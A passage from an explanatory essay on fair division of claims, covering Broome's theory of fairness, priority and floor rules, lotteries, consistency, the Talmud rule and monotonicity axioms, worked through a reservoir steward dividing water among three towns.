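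xᵢ = min{cᵢ, λ·sᵢ·cᵢ},

where λ makes the awards add up to the supply. Broome can recommend the same division, but he has to say that the value of using the water outweighs a loss of fairness. Hooker's own formula, "the greatest possible proportionate satisfaction of claims", would leave the 50 units in the reservoir if one took it literally.

### Objections to starting from claims

Patrick Tomlin objects that Broome's theory starts with claims and treats fairness only as a matter of how the distributor responds to them. As Heilmann and Wintein summarise his argument, claims can themselves be fair or unfair. If the authority promised Town C 300 units because the minister grew up there, dividing water in proportion to claims repeats the favour in every dry year. Broome's defenders could reply that C never had a valid claim to the extra water, so the steward should have used a smaller figure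 for C's claim. But then something other than proportional satisfaction has to explain why the claim was invalid, which supports Tomlin's point.

Heilmann and Wintein add that some problems of fairness involve no claims at all. In their example, three people own odd gloves and can sell each matching pair for one euro. Ann has one left glove and two right ones, Bernie has three left and one right, and Charlie has a single right glove. Alone they would earn 1, 1 and 0 euros, but together they can earn 4. Nobody owes any of them a fixed sum, yet some divisions of the 4 euros seem fairer than others. One method considers every order in which the three could join the group and gives each person the average of what they add. Ann gets 1.50 euros, Bernie 2 and Charlie 0.50. O'Neill's rule applies the same idea to claims.

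These objections limit where Broome's theory applies more than they undermine it in the case of the towns, where the authority has made definite commitments. Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, finds several problems with the theory but still defends its central requirement of proportionate satisfaction. Curtis's version applies less widely for another reason. According to *To be fair* (2023), he treats claims as amounts and leaves out their strength, so he cannot account for what Town A does with its water.

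### Putting some claims first

Under Broome's formula, Town A's need increases its share, but B and C always get something. He considered this very important and wrote that weaker claims "must not simply be overridden by stronger ones." Strict priority for drinking water does override them. The steward gives Town A its full 100 units, then divides the other 100 between B and C in proportion to their claims, with 40 going to B and 60 to C.

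Treating A's claim as five times as strong as the others would divide the 200 units the same way as strict priority. The two methods give different results in a worse drought. If the reservoir holds only 100 units, strict priority gives all of them to A, while the weighted method gives A 50 units, B 20 and C 30. If A's residents cannot survive on 50 units, that is a powerful argument for strict priority. A follower of Broome could accept this argument, but would say that saving lives matters more in this case than being fair to the farmers.

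Insolvency law works in a similar way. *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy* (Flores-Szwagrzak, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, 2020) describes a typical order in which employees come first, tax authorities second and other creditors third. The United States Bankruptcy Code ranks creditors in classes and requires proportional payment within each class, and European law follows the same pattern. The top class receives the total of its claims or the whole supply, whichever is smaller, and its members divide this in proportion to their claims. The next class does the same with what is left, and so on.

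Flores-Szwagrzak and his co-authors proved that these are the only rules that satisfy four axioms:

- *Bilateral consistency.* If the steward takes any two claimants and the total they received, and applies the rule to them alone, they get the same awards again.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in the claims or the supply cause only small changes in the awards.
- *Restricted additivity.* Suppose the same claimants hold the same claims in two problems, and everyone receives something in both. Then the steward can solve the problems separately or add them together, with the same result.
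- *Dual restricted additivity.* The same holds if everyone loses something in both problems.

The two additivity axioms remove any reason to fight over whether to combine cases. Suppose the reservoir holds 200 units this year and 400 next year. If the steward treats the years separately, equal awards gives the towns totals of 166⅔, 216⅔ and 216⅔. If the steward pools them, the claims are 200, 400 and 600, the supply is 600, and each town gets 200. Town A would lobby for pooling, and B and C would lobby against it. Equal losses gives totals of 33⅓, 183⅓ and 383⅓ when the years are separate, but 0, 200 and 400 when they are pooled. The proportional rule gives totals of 100, 200 and 300 either way.

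The axiom applies only when everyone receives something, so that it allows for priority. Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues imagine a mother who leaves her money to all her children and a father who disinherits one of them. A court that merged the two estates would defeat the father's wishes. Pooling also changes the result if Town A has strict priority and the reservoir holds 50 units one year and 200 the next. A gets 150 units if the steward divides each year's water separately, but 200 if the steward pools the two years. Since B and C receive nothing in the first year, the axiom does not require the results to match.

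The proof begins with two claimants. Continuity and the two additivity axioms leave two possibilities: the steward divides in proportion, or one claimant always comes first. Consistency then requires these pairwise relations to form a single ranking. If the steward must also treat equal claims equally, it cannot rank one claimant above another, and only the proportional rule remains. In 2000, Moulin identified a larger class that includes these rules and also allows weighted forms of equal awards and equal losses within a priority class.

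The axioms do not determine who should come first, and lawyers have long worked on that question without settling it. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) still discusses when shareholders' loans to their own firm should rank below other debts, and what special protection employees and victims of the firm's wrongdoing should have.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

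Ranking whole towns is crude if people in all three drink from the reservoir. Suppose the wells in B and C fail, and every town now needs its first 50 units for drinking. The steward can split each town's claim into 50 units for drinking and the rest for other uses. The drinking claims come first and use 150 units. The other claims are 50, 150 and 250, and the remaining 50 units cover one ninth of each. The towns end up with 55.6, 66.7 and 77.8 units.

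The floor rule that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose gives the same division when the floor L is 50. Let mᵢ be the smaller of cᵢ and L, let M be the sum of these guaranteed amounts, and let C be the sum of all the claims. The award is

xᵢ = mᵢ + (cᵢ − mᵢ)·(E − M)/(C − M).

As before, L drops if the supply cannot cover it. The methods described so far respond quite differently to a deeper drought:

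| Treatment of Town A's need | Awards with 200 units | Awards with 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| None: all claims equally strong | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 16⅔, 33⅓, 50 |
| A's claim five times as strong | 100, 40, 60 | 50, 20, 30 |
| A's claim has strict priority | 100, 40, 60 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Floor of 50 for every town | 55.6, 66.7, 77.8 | 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ |

For any given L, the floor rule is the only rule that satisfies two axioms. Under the first, each claimant receives at least L or their full claim, whichever is smaller, with L lowered as above when the supply is too small. Under the second, claimants above the floor cannot gain as a group by shifting parts of their claims among themselves, as long as each claim stays above the floor. With a floor of 50, for example, Towns B and C receive a total of 144.4 units whether their claims are 200 and 300 or 100 and 400.

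Bandyopadhyay and her co-authors show that a requirement about information can replace the second axiom. The requirement is that, once the claims below the floor are fixed, each claimant's award may depend only on their own claim, the total of all claims and the supply. If B's and C's claims are both above the floor, Town A can therefore check its award without knowing how the other 500 units of claims divide between them, as it can under the proportional rule.

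An earlier proposal avoids choosing L. Giménez-Gómez and Peris suggested in 2014 that everyone should first receive an amount equal to the smallest claim, if the supply allows it, and that the rest should be divided in proportion to unmet claims. With 400 units, each town would get 100, and B and C would then get another 33⅓ and 66⅔. But the smallest claim may have nothing to do with need. If a hamlet with a claim of 10 units joined the scheme, the floor for everyone would fall to 10.

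A single floor for all towns also makes sense only if they need the same amount, which is unlikely if Town C has three times as many residents as Town A. Suppose instead that the towns need 30, 60 and 90 units for drinking. The steward meets these needs first, which takes 180 units, and divides the last 20 in proportion to the unmet claims of 70, 140 and 210. The towns receive 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units, the same as under the proportional rule without a guarantee. This happens whenever needs are in the same proportion as claims. A guarantee therefore helps Town A only if drinking needs make up a larger share of its claim than of the other towns' claims.

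### When the good cannot be divided

Suppose the authority also owns one mobile treatment plant, and Towns A and B have equally strong claims to it. Half a plant is useless, and giving the whole plant to either town treats equal claims unequally. Most people would toss a coin, and Broome thought his theory explained better than any other why this is fair.

Piller explains that the towns can be treated equally in outcome or in procedure. The outcome will be unequal however the coin lands, but a fair coin makes the procedure equal by giving both towns the same chance. A lottery is therefore fairer than simply choosing a town, but less fair than keeping the plant in storage. The authority should hold a lottery when the benefit of using the plant outweighs the remaining unfairness, which it usually will. Piller thinks there are exceptions in competitive settings, such as when two children would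 each rather stay at home than see the other win the choice of a family outing.

Kornhauser and Sager defended lotteries on different grounds in 1988. On their view, which Piller calls the *fair-share* view, a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal chances, so everyone gets an equal share and no unfairness remains. Piller objects that no cake is left after a cake is divided, but after a lottery distributes the chances, somebody also gets the whole good. He argues that Peter Stone and Tim Henning, in their surveys of the arguments for lotteries, criticised the fair-share view and wrongly thought this answered Broome.

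For unequal claims, which are harder, Broome suggested a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim. Hooker asks us to imagine one dose of medicine that could save either your life or his little finger. If your life is a thousand times as important as his finger, a weighted lottery would give him roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. Hooker sees no reason to accept even that small a risk of letting you die to save his finger.

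Piller points out that this example mixes fairness with a huge difference in benefit. He prefers a case in which two people finish a job early and one can go home. If their contributions were 51 and 49 per cent, giving the second person no chance seems worse than running the risk that she wins. If they were 90 and 10 per cent, it would be seriously unfair for the second person to win, and only slightly unfair to deny her a small chance. Piller concludes that Broome's theory supports weighted lotteries only when claims are close in strength, and Broome did write that lotteries are for claims that are "equal or roughly equal". This answers Hooker, but the weaker claimant's chance has to fall to zero at some point as the stronger claimant's share rises from 51 to 90 per cent, and the theory does not determine where.

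James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise the related worry that nobody could calculate the right weights. Piller replies that hours of work are easy to count. If a lottery had to settle a harder comparison, such as one person's arm against another's finger, he would accept any chance between about 75 and 98 per cent for the stronger claim. That range is too wide to guide a steward who must choose and defend one number.

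Water can raise the same difficulty if it arrives in units too large to split. Suppose the steward has two tankers of 100 units each, and each tanker can visit only one town. The proportional awards of 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100 units are then one third of a tanker for A, two thirds for B and a full tanker for C. Curtis's method is to hand out the whole units first and hold a lottery for the remainder. Town C is certain to get one tanker, and the other goes to A with a chance of one third or to B with a chance of two thirds. Each town receives its proportional award on average, which for Curtis makes the procedure completely fair. Broome would also consider how the lottery turns out. If A wins, the towns receive 100, 0 and 33 per cent of their claims. If B wins, they receive 0, 50 and 33 per cent. The second result is closer to equal satisfaction, so Broome would have a reason to give B more than a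 two-thirds chance.

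## Consistency: whether every part of a division is fair by the same rule

A steward can rarely supply every claimant at the same time. Suppose the canal to Town B opens in April and the canals to A and C open in May. In April, the steward calculates how to divide the 200 units among the three towns and sends B its award. If it applies the same rule in May to divide the remaining water between A and C, they should get the amounts it calculated in April. A rule is *consistent* if this holds for every claims problem, whichever claimants receive their awards first.

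Suppose a rule awards xᵢ to each claimant i. Consistency requires that if the same rule divides any group's combined awards among its members, using their original claims, each member again receives xᵢ.

The proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules are all consistent. Under the proportional rule, B takes 66⅔ units in April, and the remaining 133⅓ cover a third of A's and C's claims, as before. Under equal awards, B takes 66⅔ and the other two split 133⅓ equally. Under equal losses, B takes 50, leaving 150. A gets nothing because half of the 250-unit shortfall is more than its whole claim, so C gets all 150.

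This property has failed in practice, though it seems obvious. When Oklahoma became a state in 1907, it received five seats in the House of Representatives, and the House grew by five to make room for them. The largest-remainder method rounds each state's share down and gives the spare seats to the states with the largest fractions. Nothing had changed for the other states, yet recalculating the seats by this method moved one from New York to Maine.

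### Settling claims in batches

Even with a consistent rule, the steward has to know all the claims and calculate the whole division before releasing any water, because B's award in April depends on what A and C are owed. Consistency also provides no guarantee if rain refills the reservoir between April and May.

After a town receives its award, the steward can delete it from the list or keep it there with a claim of zero. *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems* (Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson, 2023) studies the second method and shows that the choice can matter. It describes a rule that is proportional for up to three claimants and switches to equal awards for four or more. Suppose a Town D with a claim of 100 joins the scheme, so that each of the four towns gets 50 of the 200 units. If D receives its 50 and stays on the list at zero, A, B and C still get 50 each. If the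 steward deletes D instead, the rule becomes proportional, and they get 25, 50 and 75. The choice makes no difference under a rule that satisfies *null claims consistency*, which means that removing a claimant with a claim of zero never changes anyone else's award.

*Bilateral consistency*, introduced earlier among the axioms for priority classes, tests only pairs of claimants. *Converse consistency* requires a rule to choose a division for the whole group if, for every pair of claimants, the rule would split their combined total as that division does. An auditor could therefore check a division two claimants at a time, which takes three comparisons for three towns and 4,950 for a hundred.

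Thomson combines these two properties in what he calls the Elevator Lemma. Suppose one rule is bilaterally consistent, another is conversely consistent, and they agree whenever there are only two claimants. In any division by the first rule, each pair of claimants then has the shares that either rule would give them, so the second rule must produce the same division. The two rules therefore agree for any number of claimants, and a good method for two people can determine how to divide among many.

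### The contested garment

The best-known method for two people comes from the Mishnah, a legal code completed about 1,800 years ago that forms the core of the Talmud. Two people hold a garment. If both claim all of it, each gets half. If one claims all of it and the other claims half, the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. Proportional division would give them two thirds and one third. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the second person concedes half the garment, so they dispute only the other half and split it equally.

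The textbook chapter *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* extends this reasoning to other amounts. If the garment is worth 100 and the claims are 50 and 80, the first person concedes 50 and the second concedes 20. They split the contested 30 equally and end up with 35 and 65. In general, claimant 1 receives

x₁ = a₁ + (E − a₁ − a₂)/2,

where a₁ = max{E − c₂, 0} is what claimant 2 concedes and a₂ = max{E − c₁, 0} is what claimant 1 concedes. These concessions are the minimal rights from the basic model. Economists call the method the *contested garment rule* or "concede-and-divide".

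It is the only rule for two claimants that meets three requirements. Equal claims must receive equal awards. Any part of a claim above the supply must make no difference. Giving each claimant its minimal right first, then dividing the rest, must produce the same result as dividing everything at once. Dietzenbacher and colleagues set out the proof, which follows the economist Nir Dagan. Suppose Towns A and B share 125 units, with A claiming 100 and B claiming 200. B's minimal right is the 25 units that would be left if A's claim were met in full. Once B has those, 100 units remain and B's claim falls to 175. The second requirement cuts that claim to 100, the same as A's, so the towns split the remaining units equally. A gets 50 in total and B gets 75.

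A large claimant would object to the second requirement. If A and B had only 100 units between them, each would get 50, although B's claim is twice as large. The garment case also differs from the towns' case. When two people each claim a whole garment, they cannot both be its sole owner, and splitting the disputed part is a natural response to not knowing who is right. The steward, however, knows that all the towns' claims are valid.

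### Three widows and one rule

Elsewhere the Mishnah considers a man who promised his three wives 100, 200 and 300 and died with less than 600. Rabbi Nathan ruled on three possible estates:

| Estate | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The division is equal for an estate of 100 and proportional for 300, but for 200 it is neither. Rabbinic scholars struggled with the passage for centuries. Some thought it left out special circumstances, and one suspected a copying error. Hai Gaon suggested a connection with the garment, but he did not explain it and withdrew the idea. Isaac Alfasi, and later Maimonides, preferred equal awards.

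The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found the connection in 1985. If any two of the widows pool their awards and divide the total by the contested garment rule, they get the same awards back. With the towns in place of the widows, the checks are:

| Supply | Pair | Joint total | Conceded | Contested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | any two | 66⅔ | nothing | 66⅔ | 33⅓, 33⅓ |
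| 200 | A and B | 125 | 25 to B | 100 | 50, 75 |
| 200 | A and C | 125 | 25 to C | 100 | 50, 75 |
| 200 | B and C | 150 | nothing | 150 | 75, 75 |
| 300 | A and B | 150 | 50 to B | 100 | 50, 100 |
| 300 | A and C | 200 | 100 to C | 100 | 50, 150 |
| 300 | B and C | 250 | 50 to C | 200 | 100, 150 |

The proportional division of 200 units fails this test. Towns A and B would hold 33⅓ and 66⅔, a total of 100. Each town claims at least 100, so the garment rule would give them 50 each.

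Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that passes the test for all pairs. *Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* uses a device by Marek Kaminski to show that one exists. Each town has a vessel made of two tanks, one above the other, and each tank holds half of the town's claim. The tanks are joined by a neck so thin that its volume can be ignored. All the vessels have the same height and base area, so a town with a small claim has short tanks and a long neck. The steward connects the vessels and pours in the supply, and the water settles at the same level in all of them. With two vessels, this reproduces the contested garment rule. With more than two, the steward can disconnect them all and reconnect any pair. No water will flow, because the levels already match, so the division agrees with the garment rule for that pair.

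No other division passes. Suppose two different divisions did. Both add up to the same supply, so some town A gets more in the first and another town B gets more in the second. The garment rule never gives either member of a pair less when their joint total grows. If A and B together hold at least as much in the first division as in the second, B must also get at least as much in the first, which is a contradiction. If they hold less together in the first, A cannot get more there, which is also a contradiction.

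Economists call the resulting method the *Talmud rule*. When the supply is at most half of the total claims, it applies equal awards to half-claims:

xᵢ = min{cᵢ/2, λ}.

When the supply is larger, it divides the shortfall in the same way:

xᵢ = cᵢ − min{cᵢ/2, λ}.

With 400 units in the reservoir, the towns lose 50, 75 and 75, which leaves them with 50, 125 and 225. (Switching at a fraction of the claims other than one half gives a wider family of rules.)

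The rule is awkward for the steward because Town A can receive the same amount in a severe drought as in a mild one. All three towns share the first 150 units equally, so Town A gets 50, and it gets nothing more until the reservoir holds 450. Between 250 and 350 units, all the extra water goes to Town C. Accepting both consistency and the garment rule means accepting this pattern, but someone who finds it unreasonable can reject the garment rule and keep consistency.

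### The connection with the nucleolus

Aumann and Maschler did not start with pairs of widows. They translated Rabbi Nathan's three cases into cooperative games, which describe what each group of players can secure for itself, and tried out known solutions. In these games, a group can secure whatever is left after everyone outside it has received their full claim:

v(G) = max{E − (sum of claims outside G), 0}.

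One solution, the *nucleolus*, matched Rabbi Nathan's figures exactly. A group's surplus is what it receives minus what it can secure, and the nucleolus is the division that makes the smallest surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. With 200 units, B and C can together secure 100, because A claims only 100. No other group short of all three towns can secure anything. A's surplus is therefore its award, and the joint surplus of B and C is their joint award minus 100. These two surpluses add up to 100, so the smaller is largest when both are 50, which means A receives 50 units. B and C then share 150 units, and an equal split makes the smaller of their individual surpluses as large as possible, giving a division of 50, 75 and 75.

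David Schmeidler defined the nucleolus in 1969, so it could hardly explain Rabbi Nathan's reasoning. The game theorist A. I. Sobolev had characterised the nucleolus by a set of axioms that included a form of consistency, and this work led Aumann and Maschler to the contested-garment rule.

The match gives the steward little independent reason to adopt the Talmud rule, because the game already assumes that the part of a claim above the supply doesn't count. If the authority had promised Town C 3,000 units instead of 300, every group could secure the same amount as it can now. An advocate of proportional division would reject the game for the same reason they would reject the garment rule.

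### How random arrival fails

O'Neill's average over orders of arrival, which economists call the *random arrival rule*, is the *Shapley value* of the same game. This is the method used to divide the 4 euros among the three glove owners. The rule gives the same awards as the contested garment rule when there are two claimants, but it is not consistent when there are three.

When the towns share 200 units, the rule gives 33⅓ to A and 83⅓ each to B and C. Suppose C collects its 83⅓ units and the steward applies the rule again to A and B, who have 116⅔ left. If A arrives first, it takes 100 and leaves 16⅔ for B. If B arrives first, it takes everything. The averages are 50 for A and 66⅔ for B, so A has gained 16⅔ units at B's expense just because C has collected its water. Dietzenbacher and colleagues use the same claims and supply but give B its share first, in which case A gains the same amount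 at C's expense.

If the steward recalculates after each payment, Town A will want another town to collect first. The pairwise audit also fails. Random arrival and the garment rule agree for two claimants, so every pair would approve the division 50, 75 and 75, but random arrival doesn't choose that division for all three.

The uniqueness proof also shows that O'Neill's method of overlapping claims and the adjusted proportional rule are not consistent. Both match the garment rule when there are two claimants, but the Talmud rule is the only consistent way to extend it to more. For example, the adjusted proportional rule awards 40, 80 and 80 from a supply of 200. If A and B divided their combined 120 units again by the same rule, they would get 50 and 70 instead of 40 and 80.

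Random arrival is defensible when claimants really do race to the bank and nobody knows who will win. It then gives each claimant what they could expect on average, which should change when one competitor leaves, because A has one rival to beat instead of two. The steward is not running a race, so this defence does not apply. With many claimants, the steward also has a practical reason to avoid the rule. Thomson reports a 2013 result by Haris Aziz that computing random arrival awards is, in general, at least as hard as the hardest counting problems.

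### Parametric rules and Young's theorem

In the rules that pass (proportional division, equal awards and equal losses), a town's award depends only on its own claim and on a number λ that is the same for every town. When B leaves with its award, the steward can keep the same λ for A and C, and their awards still add up to the water that remains.

A *parametric rule* is any rule defined by a function f(c, λ) that is continuous and never decreases as λ rises. For every claim c, the function equals zero at the lowest value of λ and c at the highest. The steward raises λ until the awards xᵢ = f(cᵢ, λ) add up to the supply.

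| Rule | f(c, λ) | Range of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λc | 0 to 1 |
| Equal awards | min{c, λ} | 0 to ∞ |
| Equal losses | max{c − 1/λ, 0} | 0 to ∞ |
| Talmud | min{c/2, −1/λ} for λ < 0; c/2 for λ = 0; max{c/2, c − 1/λ} for λ > 0 | −∞ to ∞ |

For equal losses, 1/λ is the common loss, so that a higher λ means more water for everyone.

Parametric rules are consistent. Young proved in 1987 that, conversely, any rule that is continuous, consistent and treats equal claims equally must be parametric. So if the authority accepts these three requirements, it only has to choose a function f.

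The proof is easiest to follow for rules that give every claimant part of each additional unit of supply. It uses an imaginary town with a fixed claim, say 100. Define f(c, λ) as the award of a town with claim c when it shares with only the imaginary town, which receives λ. Suppose the imaginary town joins A, B and C, and the supply increases until the three real towns together receive 200 units again, which continuity makes possible. By consistency, if the imaginary town leaves with its award, the real towns' awards don't change, so they are the same as before it joined. If B and C leave instead, A and the imaginary town also keep their awards, so A's award is f(100, λ). The same argument gives f(200, λ) for B and f(300, λ) for C, with the same λ. Under the proportional rule, the steward would have to raise the supply to 233⅓ units, and λ would be 33⅓.

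Young's paper, *On Dividing an Amount According to Individual Claims or Liabilities*, describes the same rules as ways of optimising an objective. Every consistent and continuous method of taxation optimises a sum in which each person contributes a separate term, and similar results hold for creditors. For example, equal awards minimises the sum of xᵢ², equal losses minimises the sum of (cᵢ − xᵢ)², and the proportional rule minimises the sum of xᵢ²/cᵢ. These rules are consistent because the terms are separate. If A and C could improve their part of the sum by dividing their water differently, the whole sum would improve too, so the original division would not have been the best one. The designers of an AI steward can therefore write the rule as an objective to optimise. They need to choose it carefully, because these three objectives look similar but lead to very different awards for Town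 A.

Consistency also helps to decide between the floors that might protect small towns. Giménez-Gómez and Peris set the floor at the smallest claim, which gives the towns 100, 133⅓ and 166⅔ when the supply is 400. Once A has collected its 100 units, the smallest remaining claim is B's 200. The remaining 300 units are too few to give B and C 200 each, so the rule splits them equally and C loses 16⅔ units to B. With a fixed floor of 50 units, B's and C's shares stay the same when A leaves. Some rules for two claimants first divide the supply equally up to some amount and then divide the rest in proportion to unmet claims. Thomson reports that such a rule has a consistent extension to larger groups only if that amount is a constant, lowered to the smaller claim where necessary. The authority therefore has a reason to set the floor itself rather than derive it from the list of claimants.

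Young's theorem assumes that equal claims deserve equal awards, which rules out any priority for Town A's drinking water. Without that assumption, each town can have its own function fᵢ. Strict priority is then consistent, provided that the ranking of any two towns never depends on which other towns are on the list. Thomson also describes a version by Kaminski in which claimants have types, and a type can include more than the size of a claim. A consistent rule can therefore give extra weight to need. Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues note that all the major families of rules satisfy consistency and continuity.

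### Fairness or convenience

Young's paper presents consistency as a basic principle of distributive justice: if a division is fair to a group, every subgroup should see it as fair too. A scoring system that the United States once used for organ transplants shows the appeal of this idea. Each patient had a medical score plus a bonus of up to ten points, which depended on the fraction of the list that had waited no longer than they had. Suppose four patients, listed from longest wait to shortest, have medical scores of 16, 21, 20 and 23. Their bonuses are 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so the second patient ranks first, followed by the first, the fourth and the third. After the second patient receives an organ, the bonuses of the other three become 10, 6.7 and 3.3, and their order reverses, although nobody's health or waiting time has changed.

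Others have described consistency as an operational principle unrelated to fairness. Thomson (2012), in *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation*, disputes both the fairness and operational interpretations that earlier authors offered, though he thinks a version of each can be defended. The idea that every part of a fair whole must be fair is open to question. Suppose the authority guaranteed each town at least half of the average award. Town A's guarantee would then depend on how much Town C received, and it would change if the steward looked at A and B alone. Yet a guarantee that compares each town with the whole group is not obviously unfair.

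Thomson bases his own defence of consistency on solidarity. When some claimants leave, and those who remain had no part in it, the change should affect all of them in the same direction. Suppose B leaves with its award. A and C now share the same total as before. If the steward hands out all of it, they cannot both gain or both lose, so solidarity requires that neither award changes, which is what consistency means. Random arrival breaks this requirement, because when B collects its water, A gains 16⅔ units and C loses 16⅔.

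*A theory of fairness from consistency* (2025) goes further and derives the axiom from a conception of fairness. This conception combines Broome's account with a non-comparative requirement and Aristotle's principle that like cases should be treated alike. It implies five axioms, of which consistency is pivotal, and together they single out the absolute priority rule that Wintein and Heilmann proposed. Unlike Curtis's principle of fairness, Aristotle's principle applies beyond a single problem.

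A consistent rule can still be unfair. A steward that always served the towns in alphabetical order would be consistent, even in years when C got nothing. The axiom extends a judgement about two claimants to larger groups, whether the judgement is good or bad.

The argument from convenience is weaker for an AI steward than for a court with paper files, because a steward that calculates the division once and stores the awards can pay the towns in any order, under any rule, without recalculating. But an inconsistent rule would still be hard to defend to the towns. Under random arrival, Town A gets 33⅓ units and B gets 83⅓, but if the two of them divided those 116⅔ units by the same rule, A would get 50. Town A could object, and the steward would have to explain why C's claim should affect how A and B share water that C will never receive.

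## What should happen when supply or claims change

Consistency applies when towns collect their water and leave while the figures stay the same. The figures can also change, for example if rain refills the reservoir in June, the authority enlarges a town's entitlement, or a new town joins the scheme. The steward then has to recalculate, and each town will compare its new award with its old one.

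### A sensible-looking rule that goes wrong

Suppose the authority reasons that in a severe drought the towns care most about what they receive, and in a mild one about what they give up. It tells the steward to use equal awards when the supply is less than half of the total claims, and equal losses when it is half or more. This rule is anonymous and preserves order, because both of its components do. But small changes around the halfway point of 300 units have strange effects:

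| Situation | Awards to A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Supply of 299 | 99⅔, 99⅔, 99⅔ |
| Supply of 300 | 0, 100, 200 |
| Supply of 300, and C's claim rises to 301 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Supply of 300, and a hamlet with a claim of 10 joins | 96⅔, 96⅔, 96⅔ |

*Resource monotonicity* requires that no award shrinks when the supply grows. Here Town A loses its whole award when the supply rises from 299 to 300 units, and it doesn't get back to 99⅔ units until the reservoir holds 599. At 300 units, Town A would gain by draining one unit from the reservoir. The steward would also have to measure the reservoir perfectly, since an error of one unit could decide whether A gets any water.

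*Claims monotonicity* requires that a town's award not shrink when its claim grows. When the authority recognises one more unit of Town C's claim, total claims rise to 601, which makes the supply less than half the total. C then loses 100 units and could fairly complain that the authority had punished it for having a larger claim.

*Population monotonicity* requires that nobody already present gains when a new claimant arrives and the supply stays the same. The hamlet takes only 10 units, but its arrival reduces C's share by 103⅓ units and raises A's by 96⅔. Town A would therefore lobby to admit the hamlet, and C would lobby against it.

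Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues group these axioms as forms of solidarity. The proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules satisfy all three, but Heilmann and Wintein's hybrid fails resource monotonicity.

The designers of a steward can't assume that a method built from resource monotonic rules will itself be resource monotonic. Thomson describes a procedure by Giménez-Gómez and Marco that starts from a list of acceptable rules. It gives each claimant the smallest amount that any rule on the list would give them, subtracts that amount from their claim, and repeats until the supply runs out. If the list contains the rules that preserve order, are resource monotonic, and give each claimant half their claim when the supply is half of the total claims, the procedure is not resource monotonic for three or more claimants.

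Thomson's survey includes the requirement that when one town's claim rises, no other town's award should rise. It also includes a possible limit, under which no award changes by more than the claim did. Suppose the reservoir holds 200 units and C's claim rises from 300 to 400. Proportional awards become 28.6 for A, 57.1 for B and 114.3 for C. Equal losses gives everything to C, so B loses its 50 units, which is within the limit of 100. Equal awards still gives each town 66⅔. *Allocation under unknown overlaps* (2026) defines a strict version of the requirement, under which a larger claim must reduce the award of every other claimant with a positive claim. Equal awards fails the strict version, but Town A could reasonably object to losing water because of a promise to C that the reservoir cannot meet.

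### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the steward forecasts a supply of 200 units and sends out the awards, and then rain brings the total to 400. It could ignore the earlier division and divide 400 units from the start. Or it could let the towns keep what they have, reduce each claim by that amount, and divide the extra 200 among the outstanding claims. *Composition up* requires both methods to give the same result. If r(c, E) is the list of awards from supply E with claims c, then for any larger supply E′,

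r(c, E′) = r(c, E) + r(c − r(c, E), E′ − E).

| Rule | First 200 units | Next 200 units | Total | 400 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 33⅓, 66⅔, 100 | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 | 66⅔, 133⅓, 200 |
| Equal awards | 66⅔, 66⅔, 66⅔ | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 100, 150, 150 | 100, 150, 150 |
| Equal losses | 0, 50, 150 | 33⅓, 83⅓, 83⅓ | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ | 33⅓, 133⅓, 233⅓ |
| Talmud | 50, 75, 75 | 25, 62½, 112½ | 75, 137½, 187½ | 50, 125, 225 |

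Under the Talmud rule, Town C receives 37½ fewer units if the forecast starts too low. More instalments make the difference larger. If the steward released the water one unit at a time and applied the Talmud rule to each release, every unit would be small compared with the outstanding claims, so the towns would split it almost equally until A's claim was nearly met. They would end up close to the equal-awards division of 100, 150 and 150, so whoever sets the delivery schedule would in effect choose the rule.

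Forecasts can also be too high. *Composition down* covers a supply that turns out to be smaller than expected. The steward can start again with the original claims, or treat the awards it has already announced as the claims on the smaller supply. The axiom requires the same result from both:

r(c, E′) = r(r(c, E), E′) for any E′ smaller than E.

If the steward announces awards for 400 units and only 200 arrive, it can start again with 200 or scale back the announced awards. The three main rules give the same awards either way. The Talmud rule gives 50, 75 and 75 if the steward starts again, and 25, 62½ and 112½ if it scales back. In practice the axiom matters only before delivery, because the steward can't recover water that a town has already used.

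The two composition axioms are dual. If claims total 600, raising the supply from 200 to 400 reduces the shortage from 400 to 200, so a rule that satisfies the axiom for increases in supply has a dual that satisfies the axiom for decreases. A self-dual rule, such as the Talmud rule, therefore satisfies both axioms or neither.

Composition down and composition up each imply resource monotonicity. Under composition down, the smaller supply is divided using the earlier awards as claims, and nobody can receive more than their claim, so no award rises when supply falls. Under composition up, each person keeps their earlier award and receives a share of the added supply, which cannot be negative, so no award falls when supply grows. The converse is false, since the Talmud rule is resource monotonic but satisfies neither composition axiom.

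Composition down applies naturally to taxation. In *Distributive Justice in Taxation* (1988), Young requires that taxpayers' current after-tax incomes determine how they share each increase in tax. A government that raises 200 this year and decides to raise another 200 can then divide the second 200 based on what people have left, without going back to their original incomes. He proved that if a method is also continuous, preserves the order of incomes, makes everyone pay more when the total rises, and divides any group's tax according to that group's incomes alone, there is some measure of utility by which everyone sacrifices equally.

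### Weights and floors under revision

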